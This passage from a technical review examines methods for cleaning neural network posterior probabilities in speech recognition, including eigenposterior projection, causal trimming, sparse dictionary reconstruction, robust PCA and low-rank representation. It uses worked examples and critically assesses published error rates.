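5. Project each centred vector onto them: $\hat{\mathbf{z}}_t = D_k D_k^{\top} \tilde{\mathbf{z}}_t$.
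6. Add the class average back, exponentiate, and divide by the sum so that the result is a posterior vector again.

The share $\sigma$ is the same for every class, so the number of directions kept differs between classes. If $\sigma$ is 100%, the projection leaves the output unchanged. If the projection keeps no directions, it maps every output of the class to the same vector.

Dighe and colleagues rounded the projected probabilities to two decimal places before the final division, because full vectors for all the training frames took up too much disk space. This sets every probability below 0.005 to zero. They also tried five decimal places and saw no significant improvement in recognition. The combination of logarithms and rounding is odd, because the logarithms make the tiny probabilities strongly influence the choice of directions, and the rounding then removes most of those probabilities.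 Some of the cleaning may therefore come from the rounding.

### An example with four classes

Suppose the average log posteriors of the first class correspond to probabilities of (0.70, 0.20, 0.05, 0.05), and the only retained direction is $(1, -1, 0, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which shifts probability between the first two classes. The network outputs (0.45, 0.15, 0.35, 0.05) for a frame of this class, assigning 0.35 to the unrelated third class.

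Subtracting the class average from the logarithms gives (−0.44, −0.29, 1.95, 0). The projection keeps only the difference between the first two entries, which leaves (−0.08, 0.08, 0, 0). Adding the average back and exponentiating gives (0.648, 0.216, 0.05, 0.05), and dividing by their sum, 0.964, gives about (0.67, 0.22, 0.05, 0.05). The projection has removed the excess probability on the third class. It has also kept some information about this frame, since the first class is still three times as probable as the second, as in the network's output, whereas the ratio in the class average is 3.5.

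Dighe and colleagues took logarithms of the posterior vectors because the vectors are heavily skewed, and their logarithms better fit PCA's assumption of a bell curve. PCA also runs on skewed data, but a few large probabilities would then dominate the result.

Using logarithms also prevents negative probabilities, because exponentials are always positive. Without logarithms, the projection in the example would turn an output of (0.98, 0.01, 0.005, 0.005) into (0.935, −0.035, 0.05, 0.05), which contains a negative probability. The log version also works with ratios between probabilities, which suits a speech recogniser that divides each posterior by the senone's frequency.

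### What projection removes, keeps and loses

Write the centred log output as $\tilde{\mathbf{z}} = \mathbf{s} + \mathbf{e}$, where $\mathbf{s}$ comes from the correct probabilities and $\mathbf{e}$ is the network's error. Each has a part inside the retained subspace, marked $\parallel$, and a part perpendicular to it, marked $\perp$. Projection leaves $\mathbf{s}_\parallel + \mathbf{e}_\parallel$. Its distance from the correct vector is

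$$\lVert \hat{\mathbf{z}} - \mathbf{s} \rVert^2 = \lVert \mathbf{e}_\parallel \rVert^2 + \lVert \mathbf{s}_\perp \rVert^2$$

Before projection, the squared distance was $\lVert \mathbf{e}_\parallel \rVert^2 + \lVert \mathbf{e}_\perp \rVert^2$. Projection removes both the error and any correct information outside the subspace, and keeps the error inside it. It brings the log output closer to the truth exactly when $\lVert \mathbf{s}_\perp \rVert^2 < \lVert \mathbf{e}_\perp \rVert^2$.

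In the four-class example, if the correct probabilities were (0.675, 0.225, 0.05, 0.05), projection lowers the squared error in the logarithms from 4.12 to 0.003, measured before the final normalisation. But if the frame did contain a little of the third sound, and the correct probabilities were (0.60, 0.20, 0.15, 0.05), projection raises the squared error from 0.88 to 1.22. The network's 0.35 for the third class was too high, but the 0.05 after projection is too low by a larger factor.

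Projection barely changes an error that lies along the retained direction. If the network outputs (0.30, 0.60, 0.05, 0.05) for a frame of the first class, the projected vector is (0.30, 0.59, 0.06, 0.06). The second class still has the largest value, even though the procedure was given the first class as the correct label.

### Why errors do not spread evenly

Projection looks very effective if errors are equally large in all directions. In a later AMI system with 3,992 senones, Dighe kept about 40 components per senone on average. Projection onto 40 of 3,992 directions would keep only 1% of the squared length of such an error.

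The last hidden layer of that network has 2,048 units, which limits its log outputs to 2,049 directions. Projection would therefore keep about 2% of the energy of an error spread evenly over those directions, which would still be an excellent result. The main difficulty is that networks make some mistakes much more often than others.

PCA keeps the directions that vary most, even if the variation comes from errors. In the 2016 procedure, the vectors collected for a senone include those from frames that the network misclassified. Suppose the network gives senone A 0.9 and senone B 0.05 on most frames of A, but reverses the two on one frame in five. The logarithm of their ratio is then 2.9 on most frames and −2.9 on the rest. This variation would probably be among the leading components, so projection would preserve the network's most common confusion.

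Kirti and Zylberberg (2026), in *Signal-Noise Factorization Isolates Nuisance Variation into Removable Subspaces*, measured how corrupting an image changes a network's features. They trained an 18-layer network to sort microscope images of blood cells into eight classes, then altered the test images with 11 kinds of corruption at five strengths each. For each image, they subtracted the clean version's 512 last-layer features from the corrupted version's. In an ordinarily trained network, 11 directions accounted for over 90% of the variance in these differences.

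Much of this variation also lay along the directions that separate the classes. The average features of the eight classes span at most eight dimensions, so if the changes were spread evenly across the feature space, about 1.6% of their variance would fall in that span. The measured share was 61%, so a projection that keeps those dimensions could remove at most 39% of the corruption.

Kirti and Zylberberg also tried the opposite operation, removing the main corruption directions. This lowered the ordinary network's accuracy because those directions also carried information about the classes. They then trained networks with a penalty on within-class variation along the directions that separate the classes, which reduced the share of corruption in the class subspace to 16%. In these networks, removing ten corruption directions raised accuracy on corrupted images from 60.9% to 69.3%, but removing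 more directions gradually undid the gain.

The 61% doesn't apply to speech, because these experiments used image features and the eight-dimensional subspace describes differences between classes, while eigenposteriors describe variation within a class. The method also needed validation images with the same kinds of corruption as the test images to estimate which directions to remove. But the results are direct evidence that the errors aren't evenly spread, and they suggest that whether a linear projection works depends heavily on how the network was trained.

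### The class has to be known first

Step 1 is the biggest obstacle to using eigenposteriors on new inputs. Each senone has its own average and directions, so choosing them requires already knowing the correct senone, in which case there is little need for the correction.

The choice of class for the projection can change which class is predicted. Suppose the third class in the example has an average of (0.05, 0.05, 0.70, 0.20) and a retained direction that shifts probability between the third and fourth classes. Projecting the same output, (0.45, 0.15, 0.35, 0.05), with this average and direction gives about (0.04, 0.04, 0.80, 0.11). The same frame therefore gets a probability of 0.67 for the first class or 0.80 for the third, depending on which label the user supplies.

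Trying every class and keeping the one with the smallest residual would usually reinforce a confident mistake, because such a mistake leaves a small residual for the wrong class. Here the residual has length 2.0 for the first class and 2.9 for the third, so this rule would choose the first class, which the network already preferred.

For training recordings, forced alignment supplies the labels. In *Exploiting Eigenposteriors for Semi-supervised Training of DNN Acoustic Models with Sequence Discrimination* (2017), Dighe, Asaei and Bourlard tried to extend the method to recordings without transcripts by using the senones on the recogniser's best decoding path as labels. These labels were too noisy, and projection made the posterior vectors worse. The paper gives no figures for this, but a result from Dighe's thesis suggests why it happened. On the easy Numbers'95 task, the recogniser got only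 2.6% of words wrong, yet 24.1% of the senones on its best paths disagreed with the forced alignment, so projection would have used the wrong subspace for about a quarter of the frames. On AMI, where about 30% of words were wrong, the labels were probably worse.

The most impressive result in the thesis also depends on labels. Dighe grouped the Numbers'95 posterior vectors by their true senones and applied robust PCA to each group. When the recogniser used the low-rank part, the word error rate fell from 2.6% to 0.4%. Dighe presents this as a best case that indicates the scope for improvement. However, grouping vectors by their true senones and making each group more uniform passes the right answer to the recogniser. Replacing every vector with the average for its true senone would probably also give a very low error rate, without using the network's output for that frame. The 0.4% is therefore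 weak evidence about how much noise a projection could remove without labels.

The Idiap researchers projected only the training outputs and trained a new network to imitate the projected outputs, so that new recordings need no labels.

### How many directions to keep

The projection should keep enough principal components to preserve real differences between frames, but few enough to remove errors. Dighe chose the share of variability to keep by training a network on the projected outputs for each setting, then measuring its word error rate on AMI development recordings.

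| Share of variability kept | Development word error rate |
|---|---|
| 50% | 29.7% |
| 60% | 29.7% |
| 70% | 29.0% |
| 80% | 29.5% |
| 90% | 29.4% |
| 95% | 29.5% |

The best setting was 70%, but the table shows no clear trend. The other five settings are all within 0.3 percentage points of one another, and 90% did slightly better than 80%, whereas we would expect settings closer to 70% to do better if it were a real optimum. Because training starts from random weights, the dip at 70% could be luck, and checking this would require repeated runs at each setting.

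The best share differs in other publications. For AMI systems with the same 4,007 senones and baseline word error rate of 32.4%, it was 80% in the 2016 paper by Dighe and colleagues, 90% in the 2017 paper and 70% in the thesis. For a stronger system with 5,000 senones and a baseline of 30.9%, the best share in the 2017 paper was 95%. It was also 95% for the later system with 3,992 senones.

Dighe and colleagues attribute the difference between 90% and 95% to the quality of the network. They argue that a weaker network makes more errors, so projection has to discard more of the variability. This is plausible, but the best setting for the weaker system varied by 20 points between publications, so a five-point difference is poor evidence for this explanation. Recognition is probably not very sensitive to the setting over a wide range.

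The systems above learned to classify single frames. Dighe later got a clearer result with a network that had also been through sequence-discriminative training, which adjusts the network to favour the correct path through a whole utterance over its competitors. The best share for this network's outputs was 100%, which means no projection. Dighe suggests in the thesis that this training changes how senones share probability, so that linear directions no longer capture the pattern. The training might also have removed many of the errors that projection would have corrected. Either way, directions that help with one network's outputs may not help with another's.

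### Removing directions from each new input

Some recent methods apply linear algebra to last-layer features at test time and need no class label. The most broadly tested of these is causal trimming, which compares altered copies of a single input. *Test-Time Adaptation by Causal Trimming* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) evaluates it on images, sound and text.

The user first chooses alterations that should not affect the class, such as changing the stain colour of a tissue slide. The method makes many altered copies of each test input, computes the last-layer features of all of them, and runs PCA on the result. The leading directions $\mathbf{e}_1, \ldots, \mathbf{e}_m$ show how the features change when only irrelevant properties change. The method removes them from the original input's feature vector $\mathbf{h}$:

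$$\hat{\mathbf{h}} = \mathbf{h} - \sum_{i=1}^{m} (\mathbf{h} \cdot \mathbf{e}_i)\,\mathbf{e}_i$$

Eigenposteriors keep the directions of greatest variance, while causal trimming discards them. The two are compatible because the variance comes from different sources. Training frames of one senone vary partly because of real differences in speech, while altered copies of one slide should not differ in any way relevant to the diagnosis.

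Liu and colleagues also work out when trimming corrects a two-class prediction. The gap between the two logits is the sum of each direction's contribution. If the removed directions contribute −3 towards the correct class and the others contribute 1, the prediction is wrong before trimming and right afterwards. If the contributions are instead 3 and −1, trimming makes a correct prediction wrong. The method therefore relies on the alterations not changing the useful features.

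The method trims the output weights of every class as well as the features, and averages the trimmed weights over the test inputs so far. Trimming both along the same directions gives the same logits as trimming the features alone, because the trimmed features have no component left in those directions. Any extra benefit must come from the averaging, which brings in directions found on other inputs. The table shows the two effects separately, as percentages.

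| Test data and measure | No adaptation | Features trimmed | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird calls from new recording sites, F1 score | 22.7 | 25.9 | 31.1 |
| Tumour slides with new staining, accuracy | 62.3 | 69.4 | 70.2 |
| Toxic comments, accuracy in the worst group | 55.4 | 67.8 | 71.8 |
| Artistic versions of ImageNet objects, accuracy | 41.8 | 43.2 | 43.6 |
| Newly collected ImageNet photographs, accuracy | 63.0 | 63.2 | 63.3 |

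The F1 score combines the share of a species' calls that the classifier finds with the share of its detections that are correct, and is averaged over species. The comment groups depend on toxicity and on which demographic groups the text mentions.

The gains were largest where Liu and colleagues knew what had changed. In the comment data, mentions of certain demographic groups were misleadingly associated with toxicity during training, and the alterations added short sentences mentioning such groups. For the two ImageNet collections, the cause of the shift was unknown, and general-purpose image alterations helped much less. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that choosing alterations requires prior knowledge of the data.

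They also used performance on the test data to choose the number of copies and the number of removed directions, both for their own method and for its competitors. With up to 128 combinations to choose from, the gain of 0.4 percentage points on the new photographs could be luck. The gains on slides and comments are too large to be luck. Reliable estimates took 128 or more altered copies per input, so the method needs a lot of computation. Methods that update the network's weights during use did better on two of the datasets, with up to 83.0% on the slides and 48.8% on the artistic images. The main comparison includes no calibration measure, so it is unclear whether the probabilities improved along with the predictions.

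*Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Latent Subspace Coefficients Search* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does report calibration, for a method that searches inside a subspace. The method uses training images to find the 16 main directions of a network's 768 last-layer features. For each test image, it tries adding 96 different combinations of these directions to the features and keeps the one that gives the output with the lowest entropy. Because it doesn't change the part of the features outside the subspace, it can correct $\mathbf{e}_\parallel$, which projection keeps, but not $\mathbf{e}_\perp$, which projection removes.

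On ImageNet photographs with the strongest level of 15 corruptions, accuracy rose from 55.0% to 57.8%, the ECE fell from 0.086 to 0.062, and log loss fell from 2.32 to 2.03. The same search in 16 random directions lowered accuracy to 49.2%, so the choice of directions mattered, but they didn't have to be exact. Directions estimated from 30 training images worked about as well as those from 50,000, although the two subspaces overlapped by only 61%.

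The search lowered the ECE even though it favors confident predictions. A variant that used gradient descent in the same subspace also lowered the ECE, to 0.067, although it raised accuracy by only half a percentage point. The original network was probably underconfident on these images, so raising its confidence brought it closer to its accuracy. On an overconfident network, the same search could make calibration worse. Low entropy also doesn't reliably indicate that a prediction is correct. With ten rounds of search instead of eight, accuracy fell below that of the unadapted network.

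## Reconstruction from a dictionary of training outputs

Eigenposteriors work only if the user already knows the class. A dictionary avoids this requirement by holding representative outputs, called atoms, from every class. For each new output, a fitting procedure selects a few atoms whose weighted sum is close to that output. If those atoms belong to the right class, the procedure both identifies the class and corrects the output.

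### From faces to spoken words

The approach comes from face recognition. In 2009, Wright, Yang and colleagues, in *Robust Face Recognition via Sparse Representation*, wrote a photograph of an unknown face as a weighted sum of training photographs of many people, with a penalty that kept most of the weights at zero. They then checked which person's photographs reconstructed the new one best. A disguise such as sunglasses changes only some of the pixels, so the researchers treated it as a separate error with few nonzero entries. With enough features, random combinations of pixels worked as well as eigenfaces.

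Zhang, Yang and colleagues doubted that the zero weights mattered, though one of them, Yi Ma, had worked on the original method. In *Collaborative Representation based Classification for Face Recognition* (2012), they argued that the method works because it fits photographs of all the people jointly to the new one. *Sparseness helps* (2015) reported that sparse weights do improve accuracy, and combined them with dense ones.

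Whatever the answer for classification, correcting an output needs sparsity. Suppose $D$ is the matrix of atoms and the penalty applies to the squares of the weights, which leaves nearly all of them nonzero. The rebuilt output is then

$$\hat{\mathbf{p}} = D\,(D^{\top}D + \lambda I)^{-1} D^{\top}\,\mathbf{p}$$

The matrix in front of $\mathbf{p}$ is the same for every input. If the atoms of all classes together span the whole space and the penalty is small, multiplying by this matrix leaves the output, including its errors, almost unchanged. A sparse method can remove more of the error because it reconstructs each output from only a few atoms.

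Speech researchers had long recognised words by comparing new recordings with stored examples, usually in terms of acoustic features. In his thesis, Dighe compared posterior vectors instead, because they vary less between speakers and because the weights then have a meaning. If $q_k$ is a speech sound and $w_l$ a word, then

$$P(q_k \mid x) = \sum_{l} P(q_k \mid w_l)\,P(w_l \mid x)$$

The probabilities $P(q_k \mid w_l)$ for one word form an atom, and the weight on that atom is the probability of the word. Usually only one word is spoken at a time, so most weights should be near zero. The formula doesn't account for how a word's sounds change from beginning to end, so Dighe gave each word many atoms.

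He tested this on isolated words, with four training recordings of each. The dictionaries recognised 97.8% of test recordings from a 75-word vocabulary and 93.2% from a 600-word one. Matching each recording to the closest stored example gave 84.7% and 73.5%. But a conventional recogniser with a hidden Markov model had already reached 98.8% and 96.0% on the same tasks. On strings of spoken digits, the best dictionary system had a word error rate of 14.6%, while Luyet and colleagues reported 5.9% for a conventional recogniser with the same number of speech sounds. Dictionaries therefore looked more useful for correcting a conventional recogniser's probabilities than for replacing it.

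### Learning the atoms

The simplest dictionary contains every training output, but it is large and repetitive. Dighe cites earlier work in which adding examples eventually helped little, because the new ones resembled those already stored. Dictionary learning compresses the collection into fewer atoms. For the spoken digits, a learned dictionary with about 3% as many vectors as the full collection lowered the word error rate from 21.4% to 14.6%. For the isolated words, one a quarter of the size did about as well as the full collection (97.2% against 97.0%).

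For training outputs $\mathbf{p}_1, \ldots, \mathbf{p}_T$, dictionary learning looks for atoms $\mathbf{d}_j$, the columns of $D$, and weights $\mathbf{a}_t$ that solve

$$\min_{D,\,\mathbf{a}_1,\ldots,\mathbf{a}_T} \; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert \mathbf{p}_t - D\mathbf{a}_t \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{a}_t \rVert_1 \quad \text{with } \lVert \mathbf{d}_j \rVert_2 \le 1 \text{ for every } j$$

The first part of the objective is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, $\lambda$ times the sum of the absolute weights, which sets many of the weights to exactly zero. Without the limit on the length of the atoms, making the atoms longer and the weights smaller could reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

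The Idiap researchers used the algorithm from *Online Learning for Matrix Factorization and Sparse Coding* (2009), which needs little memory because it processes training vectors one at a time or in small batches. For each training output, the algorithm first finds the weights with the atoms held fixed, a step called sparse coding. It then adjusts the atoms to suit all the weights found so far. Each step is a convex problem, but the two together are not, so different algorithms can produce very different dictionaries. When Dighe replaced the online algorithm with an older one, K-SVD, and kept the same sparse coding, accuracy on the 75 words fell from 97.2% to 55.8%. He suggests that K-SVD may have become stuck in a poor solution.

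To correct senone probabilities, Dighe and colleagues learned about 100 atoms for each senone in Numbers'95, from the training frames that the forced alignment had assigned to it. They joined the 557 small dictionaries into one with about 55,700 atoms. Correcting a new output takes three steps:

1. Find sparse weights $\mathbf{a}$ for the output $\mathbf{p}$, with the atoms fixed. On development recordings, $\lambda = 0.2$ worked best.
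2. Multiply the atoms by these weights to get the reconstruction $D\mathbf{a}$.
3. Normalise the reconstruction so that it is a posterior vector again.

The first step also includes group sparsity, which favours atoms from the same senone. It adds a second penalty, proportional to

$$\sum_{k} \lVert \mathbf{a}^{(k)} \rVert_2$$

where $\mathbf{a}^{(k)}$ contains the weights on senone $k$'s atoms. Suppose two atoms have weights of 0.3 and 0.4. The sum of the absolute weights is 0.7 wherever the atoms come from. The group sum is also 0.7 if they belong to different senones, but only 0.5 if they share one, because $\sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.4^2} = 0.5$.

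Unlike principal components, atoms don't have to be perpendicular, and each output can use different atoms. A dictionary can therefore represent a senone's outputs even when they follow a curved or branching pattern that no single flat subspace would fit well.

### What the penalty does by itself

In the earlier example, two related senones have probabilities of 0.45 and 0.25, and the other 0.30 is scattered over 555 senones. Suppose the dictionary has an atom that contains the two senones in the ratio 0.64 to 0.36, and every other atom belongs to unrelated senones. Sparse coding with $\lambda = 0.2$ then selects only that atom, because no other atom reduces the error enough to offset its penalty. After normalisation, the two senones have probabilities of 0.64 and 0.36 and the scatter is gone, which is the right answer if scatter was the only error.

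However, much of this improvement doesn't depend on the learned atoms. Suppose the dictionary had one atom per senone, with a 1 for that senone and 0 for the rest. Sparse coding would then subtract $\lambda/2 = 0.1$ from every probability and replace negative results with zero. The two senones would keep 0.35 and 0.15, or 0.70 and 0.30 after normalisation. The scatter disappears here too, and only the ratio is wrong. Dighe and colleagues don't report a comparison with this kind of thresholding, which would show how much the learned atoms contribute.

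With a dictionary of all classes, sparse coding can also mix atoms from different classes. In the eigenposterior example, the network output was (0.45, 0.15, 0.35, 0.05), and the average outputs were (0.70, 0.20, 0.05, 0.05) for the first class and (0.05, 0.05, 0.70, 0.20) for the third. If these two averages, scaled to length one, are the only atoms, sparse coding with $\lambda = 0.2$ uses both and gives about (0.45, 0.14, 0.30, 0.11). Most of the excess probability on the third class remains, and the fourth class's probability rises from 0.05 to about 0.11. The second atom drops out only when $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.74, and the output is then exactly the first class's average, without any information specific to this frame.

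The penalty must therefore be large enough to exclude the wrong classes and small enough to preserve real mixtures, such as frames on the border between two sounds. No value does both if the network's errors look like real mixtures.

### When sparse coding selects the right class

The theoretical case for using one large dictionary comes from Elhamifar and Vidal (2012), in *Sparse Subspace Clustering*. They wanted to sort unlabelled points into subspaces by writing each point as a sparse combination of the others. Let the columns of $Y_i$ be points from subspace $S_i$, and the columns of $Y_{-i}$ points from all the other subspaces. For a point $\mathbf{y}$ in $S_i$, they solve

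$$\min_{\mathbf{c},\,\mathbf{c}_-} \lVert \mathbf{c} \rVert_1 + \lVert \mathbf{c}_- \rVert_1 \quad \text{with } \mathbf{y} = Y_i \mathbf{c} + Y_{-i} \mathbf{c}_-$$

The method succeeds if $\mathbf{c}_- = 0$, which means that only points from the right subspace get any weight.

Elhamifar and Vidal prove that this always happens when the subspaces are independent and the points from each subspace span it. Subspaces are independent if their dimensions add up to the dimension of the space they span together. Three lines in a plane are not independent, because their dimensions add up to three and the plane has only two. The 557 senones share a 557-dimensional space, so their subspaces can be independent only if they average no more than one dimension each. That would rule out nearly all the variation within a class that projection is supposed to preserve.

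Subspaces are disjoint if they meet only at the origin, as the three lines do. For disjoint subspaces, the method succeeds for every point of $S_i$ exactly when every nonzero vector in $S_i$ that could also be built from the other subspaces takes less total weight to build from $S_i$'s own points than from the others. With hundreds of senones, the other subspaces can probably build almost any vector, so this condition has to hold for almost every possible output.

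This would be hard to check, so Elhamifar and Vidal also give a simpler condition that is sufficient but not necessary. If $S_i$ has dimension $d_i$ and all points have length one, the method succeeds when

$$\max_{\tilde{Y}_i}\, \sigma_{d_i}(\tilde{Y}_i) > \sqrt{d_i}\,\max_{j \neq i} \cos\theta_{ij}$$

Here $\tilde{Y}_i$ is a matrix of any $d_i$ linearly independent points from $S_i$, $\sigma_{d_i}$ is its smallest singular value, and $\theta_{ij}$ is the smallest angle between $S_i$ and $S_j$. The condition requires the points to be well spread out within their own subspace and the other subspaces to be at a wide angle to it.

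The required angles are large. The smallest singular value of a matrix of $d_i$ unit vectors can't exceed 1, so $\cos\theta_{ij}$ has to be below $1/\sqrt{d_i}$. For subspaces of eight dimensions, this means an angle of more than 69 degrees. Two neighbouring senones might have border frames with outputs of (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6). These vectors are 23 degrees apart, so the condition fails as soon as either senone's subspace has a second dimension. Sparse coding might still choose the right senone, but this version of the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

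A more basic difficulty is that these theorems assume noiseless points, but an output that needs correcting usually lies outside its subspace. Elhamifar and Vidal give a version of their method for noisy data but were still working on guarantees for it. *Noisy Sparse Subspace Clustering* (2013) later extended the analysis to noisy points and overlapping subspaces. No such result can help with a confident mistake, because the mistaken output looks just like a correct output of another class.

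Dighe and colleagues do not prove that the theorem applies to senones; they consider a proof outside the scope of their work. Their evidence is empirical, mainly that the summed weights have an effective rank of 1, which is inconclusive. Their fitting procedure also differs from the theorem's because it allows a residual and includes the group penalty.

### White noise added to spoken numbers

Dighe and colleagues tested the dictionary under distribution shift by adding white noise to the Numbers'95 test recordings, which contain 13,967 words. They had trained the network and learned the dictionary on clean speech only. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 decibels, the speech has 100 times the power of the noise, at 15 decibels about 32 times and at 10 decibels 10 times. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for the network's own outputs and the second is for the projected ones. The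 rest of the recogniser stayed the same, so any difference between the two comes from the probabilities.

| Test speech | Word error rate | Insertions | Deletions | Substitutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2.6% → 2.2% | 111 → 72 | 96 → 100 | 152 → 137 |
| 20 dB | 4.0% → 3.5% | 160 → 90 | 121 → 162 | 293 → 233 |
| 15 dB | 6.8% → 6.2% | 205 → 130 | 249 → 298 | 498 → 442 |
| 10 dB | 14.0% → 13.9% | 199 → 117 | 950 → 1,064 | 801 → 763 |

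Projection helped most under mild noise, where it removed 89 of 574 errors. It removed 50 of 359 on clean speech and 82 of 952 at 15 decibels. At 10 decibels, where the recogniser made the most errors, projection removed only 6 of 1,950, which could easily be chance.

The gain vanished because deletions rose. At 10 decibels, projection prevented 82 insertions and 38 substitutions but caused 114 more deletions. Deletions rose in every condition, and rose more as noise increased.

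Dighe and colleagues interpret the fall in insertions and substitutions as a sign of better probabilities, but some of it may come from trading these errors for deletions. Speech recognisers usually have a penalty for each extra word, and raising it reduces insertions but adds deletions. Projection changes how sharp the probabilities are, which could also shift the balance between insertions and deletions. Retuning the penalty separately for the original and projected outputs would have made the comparison fairer. However, a trade can't easily explain the result on clean speech, where insertions fell by 39 and substitutions by 15 while deletions rose by only 4.

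Dighe and colleagues also checked the senones directly by comparing the recogniser's best paths with the forced alignment. The share of frames with the wrong senone fell from 24.1% to 19.8% after projection, which supports their view that projection moves outputs towards the right class, at least on average. They don't report separate figures for each noise level, so the comparison doesn't show whether the senones still improved at 10 decibels.

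A possible explanation for this pattern is that mild noise mostly scatters probability, and projection can remove that scatter, while strong noise produces confident mistakes that projection can't correct. The error counts aren't enough to confirm this. Checking it would require the outputs themselves, for example to compute the residuals and entropies of wrong frames at each noise level.

It is also unclear which network produced these numbers. The 2016 paper describes recordings of digits and a network with sequence-discriminative training, but Dighe's thesis gives the same error rates for the 30-word vocabulary and a network trained on single frames. The thesis lists 17,835 test words for that vocabulary, which doesn't match the 13,967 in the table, so the 2016 paper is probably right about the recordings. The type of training matters because projection onto principal components gave no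 benefit for a sequence-trained network on AMI. If the 2016 paper is also right about the training, a dictionary can help such a network on an easier task.

### Robust PCA and the error rate of 0.4%

Sparse coding corrects each output separately. Other methods correct many outputs together, assuming that errors differ between frames while the correct pattern recurs. Suppose the columns of a matrix are 1,000 outputs of one senone. If they all follow a few patterns, the matrix has low rank. If a few columns also contain an odd entry, the rank rises, but the odd entries stand out because the other columns don't share them.

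Robust PCA separates the two by solving

$$\min_{L,\,E} \lVert L \rVert_* + \lambda \lVert E \rVert_1 \quad \text{with } M = L + E$$

where $M$ is the matrix of outputs, $L$ the low-rank part and $E$ the errors. The nuclear norm $\lVert L \rVert_*$ is the sum of the singular values of $L$, so making it small favours a low rank, just as a small sum of absolute entries favours many zeros in $E$. Candès, Li and colleagues (2009), in *Robust Principal Component Analysis?*, proved that under suitable assumptions this recovers both parts exactly, even if a fixed share of the entries contain errors of any size. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2010), in *Stable Principal Component Pursuit*, extended the result to matrices that also have a little noise in every entry, with an error proportional to that noise.

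Robust PCA's assumptions fit posterior vectors poorly. The errors have to be sparse, meaning that most entries of the matrix are right. But when 0.30 of the probability is scattered over 555 senones, nearly every entry in that column is slightly wrong, and many of these errors are large on a logarithmic scale. The errors also must not form a low-rank pattern of their own, so robust PCA would tend to keep a network's most common confusions, as ordinary PCA does.

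Robust PCA's word error rate of 0.4% on clean Numbers'95 recordings depended on grouping the outputs by their true senones, so the method cannot be used on a new recording without a transcript. The grouping may also have given away the answer. If outputs with the same true senone become alike, the search is unlikely to mistake one word for another, and substitutions did fall much more steeply (from 152 to 4) than insertions (111 to 36) or deletions (96 to 18).

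Luyet and colleagues obtained a more realistic figure by grouping similar test outputs with k-means clustering, which needs no labels, and then applying robust PCA to each group. This raised the share of frames with the correct top senone from 61.3% to 68.5%.

### Low-rank representation

A group formed without labels usually contains several senones, so its outputs may lie in several subspaces, which robust PCA treats as one. Low-rank representation, the method that *Robust Recovery of Subspace Structures by Low-Rank Representation* (2010) introduced, allows for this by adding a dictionary:

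$$\min_{Z,\,E} \lVert Z \rVert_* + \lambda \lVert E \rVert_1 \quad \text{with } M = DZ + E$$

The corrected outputs are $DZ$. The weights $Z$ must form a low-rank matrix, so its columns share a few patterns of weights instead of each using a few atoms of its own. If $D$ is the identity matrix, the method reduces to robust PCA. The 2010 paper proves that the method recovers the subspaces exactly from clean data, but its guarantee for sparse errors of any size is only approximate.

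Luyet and colleagues tested three dictionaries on Numbers'95, using the logarithms of senone probabilities. They made matrices of 1,000 test outputs drawn from a chosen number of senones. The first dictionary contained the main singular directions of only the senones in the matrix, the second contained the directions of all the senones, and the third was the matrix itself. The table shows the percentage of frames whose largest corrected probability belonged to the right senone.

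| Senones in the matrix | Dictionaries of the right senones | Dictionaries of all senones | The data itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89.9 | 53.8 | 71.2 |
| 50 | 78.2 | 51.1 | 61.5 |
| 100 | 68.9 | 49.2 | 57.3 |
| 250 | 58.1 | 50.8 | 52.1 |

The apparently impressive results in the first column depend on knowing which 10 of the 557 senones occur, because choosing those dictionaries requires that knowledge. A user who knew this could instead set the other 547 probabilities to zero, which would correct some frames and never make a correct frame wrong. Comparing the two methods would show whether low-rank representation added any benefit.

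The table has no row for uncorrected outputs. If the network's accuracy on these matrices was close to the 61.3% from the clustering test, the dictionary of all senones made the outputs worse in every row, probably because so many directions can reconstruct almost any output, including its errors. On the same assumption, using the data as its own dictionary would have clearly helped with 10 senones, made no difference with 50, and done harm with 100 or more. These comparisons are rough because the mix of senones differed between the tests.

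Luyet and colleagues used the data as its own dictionary for their remaining experiments. This requires no labels, and accuracy was less sensitive to $\lambda$ than with the dictionaries of the right senones, where a slightly wrong value could cause a sudden drop. The best $\lambda$ also changed with the number of outputs in the matrix. A drawback of using the data as its own dictionary under distribution shift is that the dictionary also contains the errors. Wei and Lin (2011), in *Analysis and Improvement of Low Rank Representation for Subspace segmentation*, found that using corrected data as the dictionary made the method more robust to heavy corruption.

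On the groups from k-means clustering, low-rank representation raised senone accuracy from 61.3% to 77.0%, compared with 68.5% for robust PCA. Luyet and colleagues conclude that the groups do contain several subspaces. The gain of 16 percentage points is surprisingly large for a method without labels. If the network had been calibrated for the whole vector, its top senone would already have been about the best guess possible from the output. The gain therefore suggests that the original probabilities were poorly calibrated, even without added noise. A better calibrated network would probably benefit less.

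### The missing nearest-neighbour comparison

For speech recognition, Luyet and colleagues saved computation by using a smaller network with 27 speech sounds as its classes. They grouped the test outputs in one of three ways, applied low-rank representation to sets of 1,000, normalised the results and passed them to the recogniser.

| Grouping of test outputs | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| No correction | 5.9% |
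| By the network's top class | 4.9% |
| By k-means clustering | 4.8% |
| By nearest training outputs | 3.5% |

The last method compares each test output with the labelled training outputs and uses the 1,500 most similar ones to classify it. Luyet and colleagues attribute its success to the accuracy of this classification. If so, the nearest neighbours might have achieved most of the gain without any low-rank step. For example, if 900 of the 1,500 neighbours belong to one class, a recogniser could assign that class a probability of 0.6. The paper doesn't test nearest neighbours alone, so the fall in error rate from 5.9% to 3.5% is evidence only for the combination. The first two groupings lowered the error rate by about one percentage point, and they are better evidence for low-rank representation because they add no new labelled information.

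The larger network with 557 senones had a word error rate of 2.6% on Numbers'95 without any correction. This was better than the best corrected result for 27 classes, so using finer classes may have helped more than correcting coarse ones.

Luyet and colleagues also describe a failure they call subspace displacement. If a matrix contains many outputs from one class and few from another, the low-rank step can rebuild the rare class's outputs from the common class's patterns. Their example is silence, which is so common that the step can rebuild neighbouring speech as silence, and a recogniser would then miss words. The extra deletions in the noise experiment are consistent with this failure, but that experiment used sparse coding with about the same number of atoms for every senone, so the cause may be different.

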